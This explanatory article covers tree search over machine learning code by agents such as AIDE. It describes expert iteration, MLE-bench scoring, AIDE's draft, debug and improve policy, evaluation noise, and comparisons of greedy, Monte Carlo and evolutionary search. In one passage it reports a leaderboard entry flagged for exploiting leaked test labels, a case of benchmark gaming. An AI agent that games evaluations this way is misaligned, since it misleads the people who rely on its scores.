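# Tree search over machine learning code guided by experiment results

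## Searching for better machine learning code and learning from the search

Tree search over machine learning code automates the trial and error of machine learning engineering. A language model writes a program that trains another, usually much smaller, model. A computer runs the program and scores the trained model on data not used in training. The language model then revises one of the programs written so far, and the cycle repeats for hours or days. The language model and the software around it are together called an agent. The software keeps every program in a tree, so that a later attempt can start from any earlier one. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known early agent of this kind, also named AIDE, as tree search in the space of code.

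The game-playing program AlphaZero became strong by training a neural network on the results of its own searches, then searching again with the better network. In principle, the same loop could improve a language model that writes training code, with the record of its attempts as training data.

### One competition and its data

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning competitions. In one of them, Aerial Cactus Identification, entrants wrote programs to decide whether an aerial photograph shows a cactus. Kaggle gave them 17,500 photographs with the answers and 4,000 without, according to *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). Entrants submitted predictions for the 4,000, and Kaggle ranked them on a leaderboard.

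The 17,500 photographs are the training data and the 4,000 are the test data. The test uses new photographs because a model can do well on ones it has already seen by memorising them, without learning to recognise cacti.

Entrants cannot see the hidden answers, so they must set aside some of the labelled photographs to test whether a change to the code helped. If they train on 14,000 and hold back 3,500, the result on the 3,500 is the validation score, which they can check as often as they like and try to raise. The result on the hidden photographs is the test score, which should be used only to judge the final solution.

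The score from a single split of this kind depends on which 3,500 photographs happened to land in the validation set. Cross-validation reduces this dependence. In the five-fold version, the entrant divides the 17,500 photographs into five equal parts and trains five times, each time leaving out a different part and scoring the model on it. Every photograph serves once as validation data, and the average of the five results is steadier than any one of them. Five-fold cross-validation also takes about five times as much computing as a single split. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes AIDE as scoring programs by this five-fold average.

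### Searching a tree

Suppose the first cactus program trains a small image network and gets 95% of the validation photographs right. A revision that adds mirrored copies of the training photographs reaches 97%. The next revision uses a larger network and crashes because it runs out of memory. An engineer could then fix the crash, go back to the 97% program and change something else, or start over with a different type of model.

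A solution tree shows each program as a point labelled with its score and each revision as a line from the parent program to its child. An operator is a procedure that produces a new program from earlier ones, for instance by repairing a crash or improving a working program. The search policy is the rule for choosing which program to extend next, and the proposer is the language model that writes the new code.

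No search can try every possible edit to a program, so the policy has to give some programs more attempts than others. Always extending the best program so far brings quick gains, but the search may keep refining a design whose best version is mediocre. If every program gets an equal number of attempts, most attempts go to bad programs.

Researchers worked on this tension in board games long before anyone applied it to code. A standard method there is Monte Carlo tree search, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. The root of the tree is the current position, and each line leads to the position after one move. The program simulates thousands of games from the root. Each simulation walks down the tree until it reaches a position that the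 tree does not yet contain, adds that position, and finishes the game with random moves. The result then travels back up the path and updates the statistics of every move along it. On the way down, the program picks the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)}+c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

Here *n(s)* is the number of visits to the position, *n(s,a)* is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *r(s,a)* is the sum of the results that followed. The left-hand term is the move's average result so far. The right-hand term is large for moves the search has rarely tried, and the constant *c* sets the weight of this term. After the last simulation (Anthony and colleagues used 10,000 per move), the program plays the move it tried most often.

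### Expert iteration

Plain Monte Carlo tree search starts each search with no information about which moves are promising. Anthony and colleagues supplied that information with a neural network and used the search to train the network. They call the method expert iteration, with the tree search as the expert and the network as the apprentice.

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which yields a collection of positions.
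2. The expert searches from each position. The share of simulations that went to each move becomes the training target for that position.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict these shares.
4. The new apprentice goes into the search formula, where it adds a bonus to the moves it rates as likely. This makes a stronger expert for the next round.

Expert iteration is one kind of amplify-then-distill loop, in which search produces better outputs than the model gives on its own and training then teaches the model to produce them directly. The model being trained, called the apprentice, can improve only if the search finds something better than the apprentice would produce alone. How fast it improves depends on the size of that gap and how much of it the training closes.

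In Hex, a search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the plain search, even though it ran at half the speed because it had to evaluate the network. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56% against the original version. Later apprentices comfortably outperformed the experts of earlier rounds.

They also tested what the network should imitate by training one network on only the move that the search finally chose and another on the full set of shares. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well (errors of 47.0% and 47.7%), but the network trained on shares was stronger by about 50 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess players. The shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training on them penalizes the network only slightly for confusing those moves.

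Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied the same pattern at far larger scale. Their AlphaZero has one network with two outputs for any position: a probability for each move, **p**, and a prediction *v* of how the game will end. Both outputs guide the search. After the game, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

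$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks as the prediction *v* approaches the actual result *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The middle term pulls the move probabilities towards **π**, the probabilities produced by the search, and the last term keeps the parameters small. AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules. In chess, it trained for nine hours on 44 million games against itself, then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 champion chess engine, and lost none. It used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 chips of a later generation to train the networks.

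### From moves to programs

The parts of this scheme have rough counterparts in machine learning code.

| Board game | Machine learning code |
|---|---|
| Position | Program |
| Move | Revision of a program by an operator |
| Network that suggests moves | Proposer |
| Evaluation of a position during search | Training run, then a validation score |
| Result of the finished game | Test score |

Code is easier to search than chess in one respect, because every program that runs to the end gets its own score, while a half-played game has no result. Jiang and colleagues build on this by having the agent evaluate each program without regard to how it was produced.

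The comparison with game search is weakest in how long an evaluation takes. On the machine that Anthony and colleagues used, 10,000 simulations of Hex took 0.3 seconds, while a training run may take hours. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AIRA2* that an agent that waits for each experiment to finish gets through roughly 1 to 20 programs a day on compute-heavy tasks. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of its training games, which took 40 milliseconds in chess. At 20 programs a day, 800 evaluations would take 40 days.

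The evaluations are also less reliable than AlphaZero's. AlphaZero only estimates the value of a mid-game position, but training corrects its estimates against the exact results of finished games. Experiments provide no exact result during the search. If a cactus program classifies 98% of 3,500 validation photographs correctly, chance in the choice of photographs alone gives that figure a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point, so another program that scores 98.2% may well be no better. Even the test score, which the search cannot see, comes from a finite sample.

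Two more differences affect the training half of the loop. AlphaZero represents chess moves as a fixed list of 4,672, so it can count how often the search visited each one. Revisions to a program are free text and rarely identical, so there is no obvious equivalent of the visit shares that worked so well in Hex. Silver and colleagues also trained a separate network for each game, whereas a proposer would have to learn from one task, such as classifying cactus photographs, and then do better on another, such as predicting taxi fares, with different data and a different measure of success.

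### MLE-bench and its measures

Much of the evidence on these agents comes from MLE-bench, which Chan and colleagues at OpenAI assembled from 75 past Kaggle competitions. They rated each task's complexity by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. Low-complexity tasks would take under two hours (22 tasks), medium two to ten hours (38) and high more than ten (15). Kaggle often keeps its test answers private even after a competition closes, so for many tasks they made a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. For the cactus task they kept Kaggle's original proportion of about 19%, so about 3,300 of the 17,500 photographs became test data.

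In the standard set-up, an agent has one graphics processor (GPU) and 24 hours per competition. It can check the format of its prediction file, but the checker doesn't return a score, so the agent has to use validation scores from the data it was given to guide its search.

Running all 75 tasks is expensive, so researchers often use one of two smaller sets. MLE-bench Lite has the 22 low-complexity tasks. MLE-bench-30 has 5 low-complexity, 20 medium-complexity and 5 high-complexity tasks, according to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who trace it to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.2-Codex lists MLE-bench-30 under AI self-improvement.

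Scores on the three sets are not comparable. OpenAI's public leaderboard breaks results down by task complexity, which shows how much the choice of tasks affects a single agent's score. The agent here is AIDE with OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview.

| Set | Tasks | Low / medium / high | Share of attempts with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench Lite | 22 | 22 / 0 / 0 | 35.9% |
| MLE-bench | 75 | 22 / 38 / 15 | 17.1% |
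| MLE-bench-30 | 30 | 5 / 20 / 5 | about 14% |

The last figure is a calculation from the leaderboard's averages for each level, assuming that the 30 tasks are typical of their levels. If they are, the same agent scores more than twice as high on Lite as on either of the other sets.

The table shows the medal rate, which is the share of runs whose solution would have won at least a bronze medal in the original competition. Kaggle's cutoff for bronze is the top 10% of teams in competitions with 1,000 or more teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999, and the top 40% in smaller ones.

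Percentile rank instead measures where a solution would have placed on the leaderboard. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compute it as $P = 100 \times (N-R)/(N-1)$, where *N* is the number of entries and *R* is the rank, so first place scores 100 and last place scores 0. Ranks that Jiang and colleagues report for AIDE show how the two measures differ. AIDE came 262nd of 3,243 in a bike-sharing contest, which is a percentile rank of 92 and, by the thresholds above, a bronze medal. It came 1,357th of 4,978 in a house-price contest, a percentile rank of 73, and 1,126th of 1,294 in a contest on tabular data, a percentile rank of 13. Neither of these results earns a medal, so both count the same toward the medal rate.

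Both measures compare an agent with people who worked under different conditions. The human entrants often had weeks or months, while the agents can use methods that did not exist when some of the competitions ran. A few tasks are also faulty. OpenAI's list of known problems includes a Lite task about requests for free pizza in which one data field gives away the answer. It also includes three Lite tasks where the top score is so close to the median that a tiny change in score can move a solution far up the leaderboard.

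Medal rates have still risen far more than such faults could plausibly explain. By February 2026, the leaderboard listed an agent called MLEvolve, running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with a medal rate of 61% across all 75 tasks in 12 hours. A higher entry, at 78%, is flagged for exploiting leaked test labels. Both the language models and the search methods improved over this period, so the rise is not due to better search alone.

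The obstacles to going further are throughput, evaluation noise and budget. Throughput is the number of programs an agent can run and score per unit of time. If an agent can run only a handful a day, its tree stays small whatever the search policy. Evaluation noise is the part of a score that does not reflect the program's quality. It becomes a bigger problem as a search grows, because each additional candidate is another chance for a mediocre program to get a lucky score. The budget is the computing and model calls that the search has to divide among its branches. One pass over MLE-bench at 24 hours per task takes 1,800 GPU-hours, and OpenAI recommends at least three passes because results vary so much between runs. Expert iteration would require still more computing, since each round of training needs a fresh batch of searches.

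## How AIDE drafts, debugs and improves code in a tree

AIDE treats machine learning engineering as an optimisation problem. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all possible programs, and let *h* be a function that gives each program a number, such as its accuracy on validation data. Jiang and colleagues, who developed AIDE at the company Weco, define the goal as finding the program with the highest score:

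$$s^*=\arg\max_{s\in\mathcal{S}} h(s)$$

AIDE differs from older automated machine learning (AutoML) tools in its choice of $\mathcal{S}$. Those tools search among options an engineer fixed in advance. H2O AutoML, for example, tries six families of algorithm with random settings from a predefined grid. If the best model for the cactus photographs lies outside the grid, a longer search won't find it. AIDE can try any program its language model can write, and it narrows the search by relying on the model to propose approaches that tend to work.

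### A score that ignores history

Jiang and colleagues call *h* stateless, which means that a program's score depends only on the program, not on what the agent did earlier. The agent can therefore compare any two programs directly and return later to one it had abandoned.

Many other agents keep their whole history in one prompt. In the widely used ReAct design, a language model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and the software appends every action and result to the prompt. This is flexible, but the prompt keeps growing. If each attempt added 5,000 tokens (word fragments) of code and output, the prompt would be 500,000 tokens long by the hundredth attempt, and the model would have processed about 25 million tokens in total. AIDE instead shows the model one earlier program and a summary of the rest. With 5,000 tokens for the program and 100 tokens of summary per earlier attempt,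 the model would process about 1 million tokens over the same hundred attempts.

Overlong prompts also cause problems in practice. Chan and colleagues tested a general-purpose agent called MLAB on MLE-bench and found that it often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

### The algorithm

Jiang and colleagues divide AIDE into five parts: the coding operator *f*, the solution tree *T*, the search policy π, an evaluator *h* that scores each program, and a summarisation operator Σ that condenses the tree into a short text.

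1. Start with an empty tree $T_0$ and an empty program $s_0$, which serves as the first base program *s*.
2. Write a new program from the base program and the summary: $s_n = f(s, \Sigma(T_{n-1}))$.
3. Run the new program and record its score: $v_n = h(s_n)$.
4. Add the program and its score to the tree, with an edge from the base program to the new one.
5. Choose the next base program: $s = \pi(T_n)$.
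6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are *N* programs, then return the one with the highest score.

The coding operator in step 2 uses one of three prompts. With the drafting prompt, the model outlines a brief plan and then writes a complete single-file Python program. With the debugging prompt, the model receives a broken program and its error messages, and must repair the program while keeping the overall approach. With the improving prompt, the model receives a working program and must make exactly one change to it.

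In step 3, AIDE runs the program, which normally prints its own validation score at the end. A second language model then reads the code and its output and writes a short report. For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues tightened this step so that AIDE marks a program as broken if it doesn't produce the file of predictions needed for submission.

The summary lists the scores of earlier attempts, the settings they tried and hints for debugging. Each prompt also includes a small preview of the data, with details such as the number of rows and the column names, so the model doesn't have to guess what the files contain.

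Step 6 requires no new experiments. If *h* is stateless, running a program again would give the same score, so AIDE can compare its stored scores.

### Choosing between drafting, debugging and improving

The search policy is a fixed rule written in ordinary code, so the language model has no influence over which program comes next. AIDE takes the first of these options that applies:

- **Draft** a new program if the tree does not yet have the required number of initial drafts.
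- **Debug** a broken program if there is one within the debugging limit.
- **Improve** the working program with the best validation score.

Weco's open-source package, *AIDE ML*, makes 5 drafts and runs for 20 steps by default. Making several drafts gives the search a choice of starting points, which matters because later steps build on the best program so far. The debugging limit caps consecutive repairs so that a program that can't be fixed doesn't use up the whole run. For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues set this limit to 20 and allowed up to 500 programs in 24 hours.

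Versions of the rule differ slightly. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of AIDE by researchers at Visa, says that AIDE chooses randomly between debugging and improving once the drafts are complete. Chan and colleagues set the probability of debugging to 1, which gives the order above. If every program so far is broken and none is eligible for repair, AIDE writes another draft.

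### One change at a time

Jiang and colleagues limit each improvement to one "atomic" change, such as a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training), so that the agent can measure its effect. Suppose a revision changes the optimiser and adds mirrored photographs, and accuracy rises by one point. The photographs may have raised accuracy by two points while the new optimiser lowered it by one. With separate revisions, the agent could keep the photographs and drop the new optimiser. Small revisions also make crashes easier to repair, since the fault probably lies in the few lines that changed.

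The drawback is that some changes only help in combination. A larger network may score worse unless the program also trains it for longer. If AIDE only enlarges the network and the score drops, the rule makes it return to the old program instead of training the larger network for longer. The language model could still propose both changes as one idea, but the prompt discourages this.

### A worked example

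The trace below applies the rule to the cactus task, with three initial drafts and a limit of two repairs in a row. The scores are invented and represent accuracy on 3,500 validation photographs.

| Program | Operator | Base program | What the new program does | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | none | Trains a small image network | 95.0% |
| 2 | Draft | none | Adapts a large network already trained on other photographs | crash (out of memory) |
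| 3 | Draft | none | Fits decision trees to the colours in each photograph | 91.2% |
| 4 | Debug | 2 | Processes fewer photographs at once | 97.1% |
| 5 | Improve | 4 | Adds mirrored training photographs | 97.9% |
| 6 | Improve | 5 | Switches to another optimiser | 97.4% |
| 7 | Improve | 5 | Enlarges the photographs | crash (mismatched array sizes) |
| 8 | Debug | 7 | Corrects the array sizes | 98.2% |
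| 9 | Improve | 8 | Averages predictions for each photograph and its mirror image | 98.3% |
| 10 | Improve | 9 | Trains for fewer rounds | 98.1% |

Program 2 crashes, but AIDE still writes program 3 before repairing it, because drafting takes priority until there are three drafts. The repaired program is the best so far, so program 5 builds on it. Program 6 runs properly but scores lower than its parent, so AIDE returns to program 5 and tries something else. The budget runs out after the tenth program, and AIDE submits program 9.

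AIDE never revises programs 1 and 3 because its policy is greedy, meaning it always extends the best program so far. Even if five rounds of work would have taken program 1 to 99%, AIDE would not try them.

The final choice is also very close, with program 9 beating program 8 by 0.1 percentage points, or three or four photographs out of 3,500.

### What real trees look like

Wang and colleagues examined 100 AIDE runs on the house-price competition, 20 with each of five language models. Each run produced 30 programs. Crashes and repairs were common. In one run, three of the five drafts failed because they relied on packages that were not installed, and AIDE repaired each in a single step. The best program in that run was the twenty-ninth of the thirty.

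In the same run, after finding a good program, AIDE tried three times to improve it by switching to another package, and all three attempts crashed because the packages were missing. One of those packages had already caused two of the drafts to fail. Wang and colleagues attribute the repeated failures to the prompts, because the prompt for improving programs left out the failed attempts and the prompt for debugging covered only the program being repaired. In another case, AIDE fixed one bug, introduced a second, and brought back the first while fixing the second. Jiang and colleagues describe the summary as a way to learn from earlier attempts without a long prompt, but it evidently omitted some important lessons.

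Repetition affected working programs too. Wang and colleagues compared programs after removing differences that do not affect what the code does, such as variable names and comments. In one tree, the last seven programs were all attempts to improve the same parent, and all seven were functionally identical. The model had received nearly the same prompt each time. Such repeats waste little time on the house-price task, where programs run quickly, but they could waste hours in the MLE-bench set-up, where a single program can run for up to nine hours.

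The proposer also changes the shape of the tree. One of the five models had a strong tendency to use a package called LightGBM, which was not installed, and most of its programs crashed. In a typical tree from this model, all five drafts were broken and AIDE had little or nothing to improve, so it kept writing new drafts and produced a wide, shallow tree with hardly any search. An engineer who took part in the study pointed out that the model might have done well if the package had been available.

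### Early results on Kaggle

Jiang and colleagues first tested AIDE in early 2024 on 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). They submitted its predictions to Kaggle by hand and recorded its place on the real leaderboards. With GPT-4 Turbo as the proposer, AIDE beat 51.4% of human entrants on average and finished above the median in 8 of the 16.

| Method | Share of human entrants beaten, on average | Competitions above the median |
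|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 51.4% | 50% |
| A person using ChatGPT | 41.2% | 19% |
| H2O AutoML | 35.3% | 19% |
| AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent | 32.3% | 0% |

The baselines had limited opportunity to improve their results. H2O AutoML and AutoGPT each had 600 seconds per competition, which is short for H2O because it trains many models. The person using ChatGPT stopped after getting a valid submission. So the table is good evidence that AIDE could produce respectable solutions without supervision, but weaker evidence that it would beat H2O if both had several hours. On most tasks in Weco's wider set of 63 competitions, AIDE's language model cost less than $1.50.

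On those 63 competitions, AIDE beat an estimated 48.2% of entrants on average. On MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues found that the models available when Weco announced AIDE would beat the median human only about 10% of the time. They concluded that Weco had chosen easier competitions.

### Early results on MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues ran AIDE with four language models on all 75 competitions. They also ran two general-purpose agents, OpenHands and MLAB, with GPT-4o.

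| Agent | Language model | Valid submission | Above the median | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

When both ran GPT-4o, AIDE won about twice as many medals as OpenHands. The fourfold advantage that Weco advertises compares AIDE running o1-preview with OpenHands running GPT-4o, so about half of it comes from the better language model.

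AIDE and OpenHands produced valid submissions about equally often with GPT-4o, which suggests that AIDE's advantage came from improving solutions after the first one worked. It is less clear whether the tree caused that advantage, because the agents ran for different lengths of time. OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. AIDE's software kept prompting the model until time ran out or the tree reached 500 programs. A fairer test of the tree would compare AIDE with an agent that works on one program at a time but keeps going for as long.

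Jiang and colleagues report a larger effect on MLE-bench Lite, where o1-preview won medals in 7.6% of attempts without AIDE and 36.4% with it. This comparison also combines the benefit of tree search with that of trying many more solutions.

A later agent, which *EurekAgent* (2026) describes, won medals in six of seven competitions selected from Lite, though with only one run each.

### AIDE against human researchers

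METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, tested AIDE on RE-Bench, its set of seven AI research tasks, such as adapting the language model GPT-2 to answer questions. RE-Bench compares agents with experts from leading AI companies and universities. Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE with o1-preview had a higher average score than the experts within the first six hours, but that the experts overtook it when they had more time.

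AIDE has an early advantage because a language model writes a program in a minute or two, so it can try many ideas while a person is still working on the first. Jiang and colleagues suggest that AIDE later fell behind because its greedy rule kept it on designs with little room to improve. When the task was to build an agent that solves Rust programming problems, AIDE kept making similar small patches instead of trying a new strategy. It also did poorly where the codebase was large or where one improvement took several steps, as one would expect from an agent that makes one change at a time to a single file.

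AIDE's best result was on a task to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Its solution beat those of all nine human experts, even with a human time budget of 64 hours. Jiang and colleagues note that this task has a robust evaluation signal. The score depends on how fast the kernel runs, which the agent can measure directly and repeatedly, so the task comes closer than most machine learning tasks to the stateless *h* that AIDE assumes.

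### What the stateless assumption leaves out

A training run depends on chance. The program usually starts its network from random parameters and shows it the training data in random order, so the same code can score 97.6% on one run and 97.9% on the next. The score also depends on how the program measures it. In AIDE the language model writes the validation code along with everything else, so one program may use a single split and another a five-fold average. A more realistic description of the recorded score is

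$$v_n = q(s_n) + b_n + \varepsilon_n$$

where $q(s_n)$ is the program's actual quality on new data, $b_n$ is the error introduced by its validation procedure, and $\varepsilon_n$ is the effect of chance in that particular run and sample of data. AIDE's search rule treats $v_n$ as if it were $q(s_n)$.

The term $b_n$ can be large. One engineer in Wang and colleagues' study wanted AIDE to maximise a measure of accuracy on validation data, but some of the programs calculated it on their training data. Others calculated it wrongly and still printed a number. AIDE then compares these numbers with correct ones and may choose to build on the wrong program. Wang and colleagues suggest that the user supply separate code to calculate the measure, which would make the scores more comparable but would not affect $\varepsilon_n$.

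Chance affects the search even when every program measures its score correctly. Suppose program 5 in the invented trace has a true accuracy of 97.5% but scored 97.9% through luck. A revision that raises the true accuracy to 97.7% will probably score below 97.9%, so AIDE will count it as a failure and go back to program 5. AIDE scores each program only once, so program 5's lucky score remains the best until another program beats it. In one of the real trees, the last 14 programs had validation errors between 0.121 and 0.124, and Wang and colleagues caution that differences this small may not mean anything.

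An experiment by Chan and colleagues shows how this affects the final choice of program. They gave AIDE with GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24, saved its best program every hour and graded each one on the hidden test data. The medal rate rose to 11.8%, but the number of medals sometimes fell along the way. AIDE replaces its best program only when another has a higher validation score, so some programs with higher validation scores must have done worse on the test data and replaced ones that would have won a medal.

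## Which branch to extend next

In the invented cactus trace, AIDE never went back to program 1, a small network that scored 95.0%, because another branch was always ahead. A less greedy search policy would have made a few more attempts to improve that network. Only experiments can show whether such attempts help, and most so far suggest that the choice of policy matters less than the quality of the revisions the language model proposes.

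### Greedy search

The simplest greedy agent is Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which keeps only one program at a time. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe its loop in *FML-bench*:

1. Ask the language model for a revision of the current program.
2. Run the revised program and score it on validation data.
3. Keep the revision if its score is strictly higher than the old one, and otherwise undo it.
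4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Like AIDE, Autoresearch cannot accept a temporary loss, such as a larger network that scores worse until the program also trains it for longer.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search also favours good programs, but it reserves some attempts for branches it has rarely tried. Toledo and colleagues adapted it to code.

1. **Select.** Start at the root of the solution tree and move to the child with the highest UCT value. Repeat until the walk reaches a program with no children.
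2. **Expand.** Ask the language model for several revisions of that program. If one crashes, keep debugging it until it works or the budget runs out.
3. **Evaluate.** Run the new programs and record their validation scores.
4. **Back up.** Use each score to update the average and the visit count of every program on the path back to the root.

For a program *v* with parent *u*, the UCT formula from Hex becomes

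$$h_{\mathrm{UCT}}(v\mid u)=Q(v)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)+\varepsilon}}$$

*Q(v)* is the average score recorded for *v* and its descendants, *N* is the number of visits, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Toledo and colleagues rescale the scores so that the worst program so far gets 0 and the best gets 1, which lets the same constant *c* work for accuracies, errors and other measures.

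The table applies the formula to the cactus trace after its tenth program. Program 4, the repaired version of program 2, stands for the whole branch that AIDE kept extending. Eight programs ran successfully, so *N(u)* = 8.

| Branch | *N(v)* | *Q(v)* | UCT with *c* = 0.25 | UCT with *c* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, small network | 1 | 0.535 | 0.896 | 1.617 |
| Program 3, decision trees | 1 | 0 | 0.361 | 1.082 |
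| Program 4, large network | 6 | 0.934 | 1.081 | 1.376 |

With *c* = 0.25, the search stays with the large network, program 4, as AIDE did. With *c* = 0.75, it picks the small network, program 1. Suppose the agent then revises program 1 once, and the revision scores 95.7%. The UCT value of program 1 falls to 1.371 because its branch now has two visits, while that of program 4 rises slightly to 1.388. The next attempt therefore goes back to the large network. If the revision had scored much higher, the search would have continued with the small network.

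A playout is the series of random moves that finishes a simulated game of Hex. Code needs no playout because every working program has its own score, which Toledo and colleagues use directly. A playout for code would require a series of further revisions, each with its own model call and training run, just to estimate the value of one program.

A program's score is an imperfect guide to which branch to extend, because it measures how good the program is now, not how good its descendants could become. If a crude first version of an excellent idea and a polished version of a mediocre one both score 95%, the score doesn't distinguish them. The only way to tell them apart is to extend them, which uses up some of the few attempts available.

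### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and breeds new ones from it. In the version by Toledo and colleagues, the steps are:

1. Draft a fixed number of programs as the first population.
2. Pick a parent at random, with better programs more likely.
3. Either ask the language model to improve the parent, or pick a second parent and ask the model to combine the two. This second operator is crossover.
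4. Run the new program and let it replace the weakest member of the population.

Crossover, which AIDE lacks, lets the agent combine ideas from different branches, such as one program's network and another's mirrored photographs.

Toledo and colleagues make the chance of picking a parent proportional to its score. Raw scores would work badly here, since a program with 98.3% accuracy would be only about 8% more likely to become a parent than one with 91.2%. They therefore rescale the scores in the same way as for Monte Carlo search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues avoid the problem in their agent AIRA₂ by using ranks. In a population of *N* programs, the program with rank $r_i$ (1 is the best) gets a weight $w_i$, and its chance of becoming the parent is its share of the total weight:

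$$w_i=(N+1-r_i)^{1/T},\qquad p(i)=\frac{w_i}{w_1+\dots+w_N}$$

The temperature *T* sets how strongly the search favours the top ranks. AIRA₂ uses *T* = 0.2, so the exponent is 5. In a population of ten, the best program then has a 45% chance, the second 27% and the third 15%, while the bottom five have a combined 2% chance. With *T* = 1, the best program would have an 18% chance. As *T* approaches 0, the rule becomes greedy. AIRA₂ uses crossover for 15% of its new programs.

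Ranks work for any measure of success, but they don't reflect how far apart two programs' scores are. The best program has nearly twice the runner-up's chance of being chosen, even if it classified only three or four more photographs correctly.

### Changing the policy and the operators separately

Toledo and colleagues tested these policies on MLE-bench Lite, mostly with the open reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They first kept AIDE's operators and changed only the policy. Monte Carlo search did about as well as greedy search with *c* set to 0, 0.25 or 0.75, and evolutionary search brought no gain either. Removing AIDE's summary of earlier attempts barely changed the medal rate.

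They concluded that the operators were holding the search back. This fits the trees that Wang and colleagues examined, in which AIDE once produced seven functionally identical revisions in a row. If every branch yields much the same revisions, the policy's choice of branch hardly matters.

Toledo and colleagues then changed the operators in several ways:

- When the model drafts or improves a program, it sees only the other children of the same parent, so that it can try something different from them.
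- When it debugs, it sees the whole chain of earlier repairs, which should stop it from undoing one fix while making another.
- The prompt asks for a simple solution at first and for more advanced ones as the parent gains children.
- The prompt encourages the model to reason at length before it answers, which roughly doubled the amount of text it generated.

| Language model | Operators | Policy | Medal rate on Lite |
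|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | AIDE's | Greedy | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | New | Greedy | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | New | Monte Carlo | 47% |

The new operators added 5.7 percentage points to the medal rate under the same greedy policy. Toledo and colleagues changed all the operators together, so we can't tell which change helped, and the longer reasoning may account for part of the gain. Switching to Monte Carlo search added about 1.5 points more. If each agent had 20 runs per task, as AIDE did, that is six or seven extra medals in 440 runs, which could easily be luck. With R1, greedy search won more gold medals than Monte Carlo search (27% of runs against 25.7%). With OpenAI's o3, the two policies had similar medal rates, but Monte Carlo search was 2.2 points ahead on gold.

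The largest gain came from the set-up rather than the policy or the new operators. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 35.2% of runs in Chan and colleagues' published results, and in 45.9% when Toledo and colleagues ran it in their own software environment. In that environment the agent can install any package it needs, and missing packages caused many of the crashes that Wang and colleagues saw. The gain may not be due to the environment alone, because Toledo and colleagues also wrote their own version of AIDE and stopped each program after four hours instead of nine, although the shorter limit did not affect performance in their preliminary tests. Comparing policies across papers is risky when differences in set-up can change the medal rate by more than ten percentage points.

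Hambardzumyan and colleagues object that evaluation noise confounds comparisons between search policies. A lucky score misdirects every policy, since greedy search builds on the lucky program and Monte Carlo search visits its branch more often. A policy that would perform best with reliable scores might therefore show no advantage.

One result from Toledo and colleagues counts against this explanation. When they let the agents search and choose by test score, greedy search with the new operators gained 15 points and Monte Carlo search gained 9.4, which would put greedy search ahead. Test scores also come from finite samples, so this result isn't conclusive. A better test would compare the policies again with every program scored in the same way.

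### A hill climber against tree search

Zou and colleagues came close to that test with FML-bench. In each of its 18 tasks, an agent tries to improve existing research code on a topic such as privacy, fairness or learning from few examples. Every agent used the same language model (GPT-5.4), code editor and evaluation software. Each had 100 validation runs per task, and Zou and colleagues repeated everything three times. They measured improvement on the test data as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible values, so raising accuracy from 60% to 75% counts as 0.15. A result below the starting point counts as 0.

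| Agent | How it searches | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search in four stages, with a journal kept by the language model | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy, one program at a time | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Greedy, with several drafts | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate attempts at ideas written in advance | 0.132 |
| AIRA, by Toledo and colleagues | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

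Autoresearch, the simplest agent, practically tied with The AI Scientist v2, the most elaborate, but their relative performance varied widely between tasks. Autoresearch had the higher average on nine tasks, The AI Scientist v2 on eight, and they drew on one. Some of these differences are unreliable. On one continual-learning task, the two agents averaged 0.375 and 0.349, with standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.34 over three repetitions.

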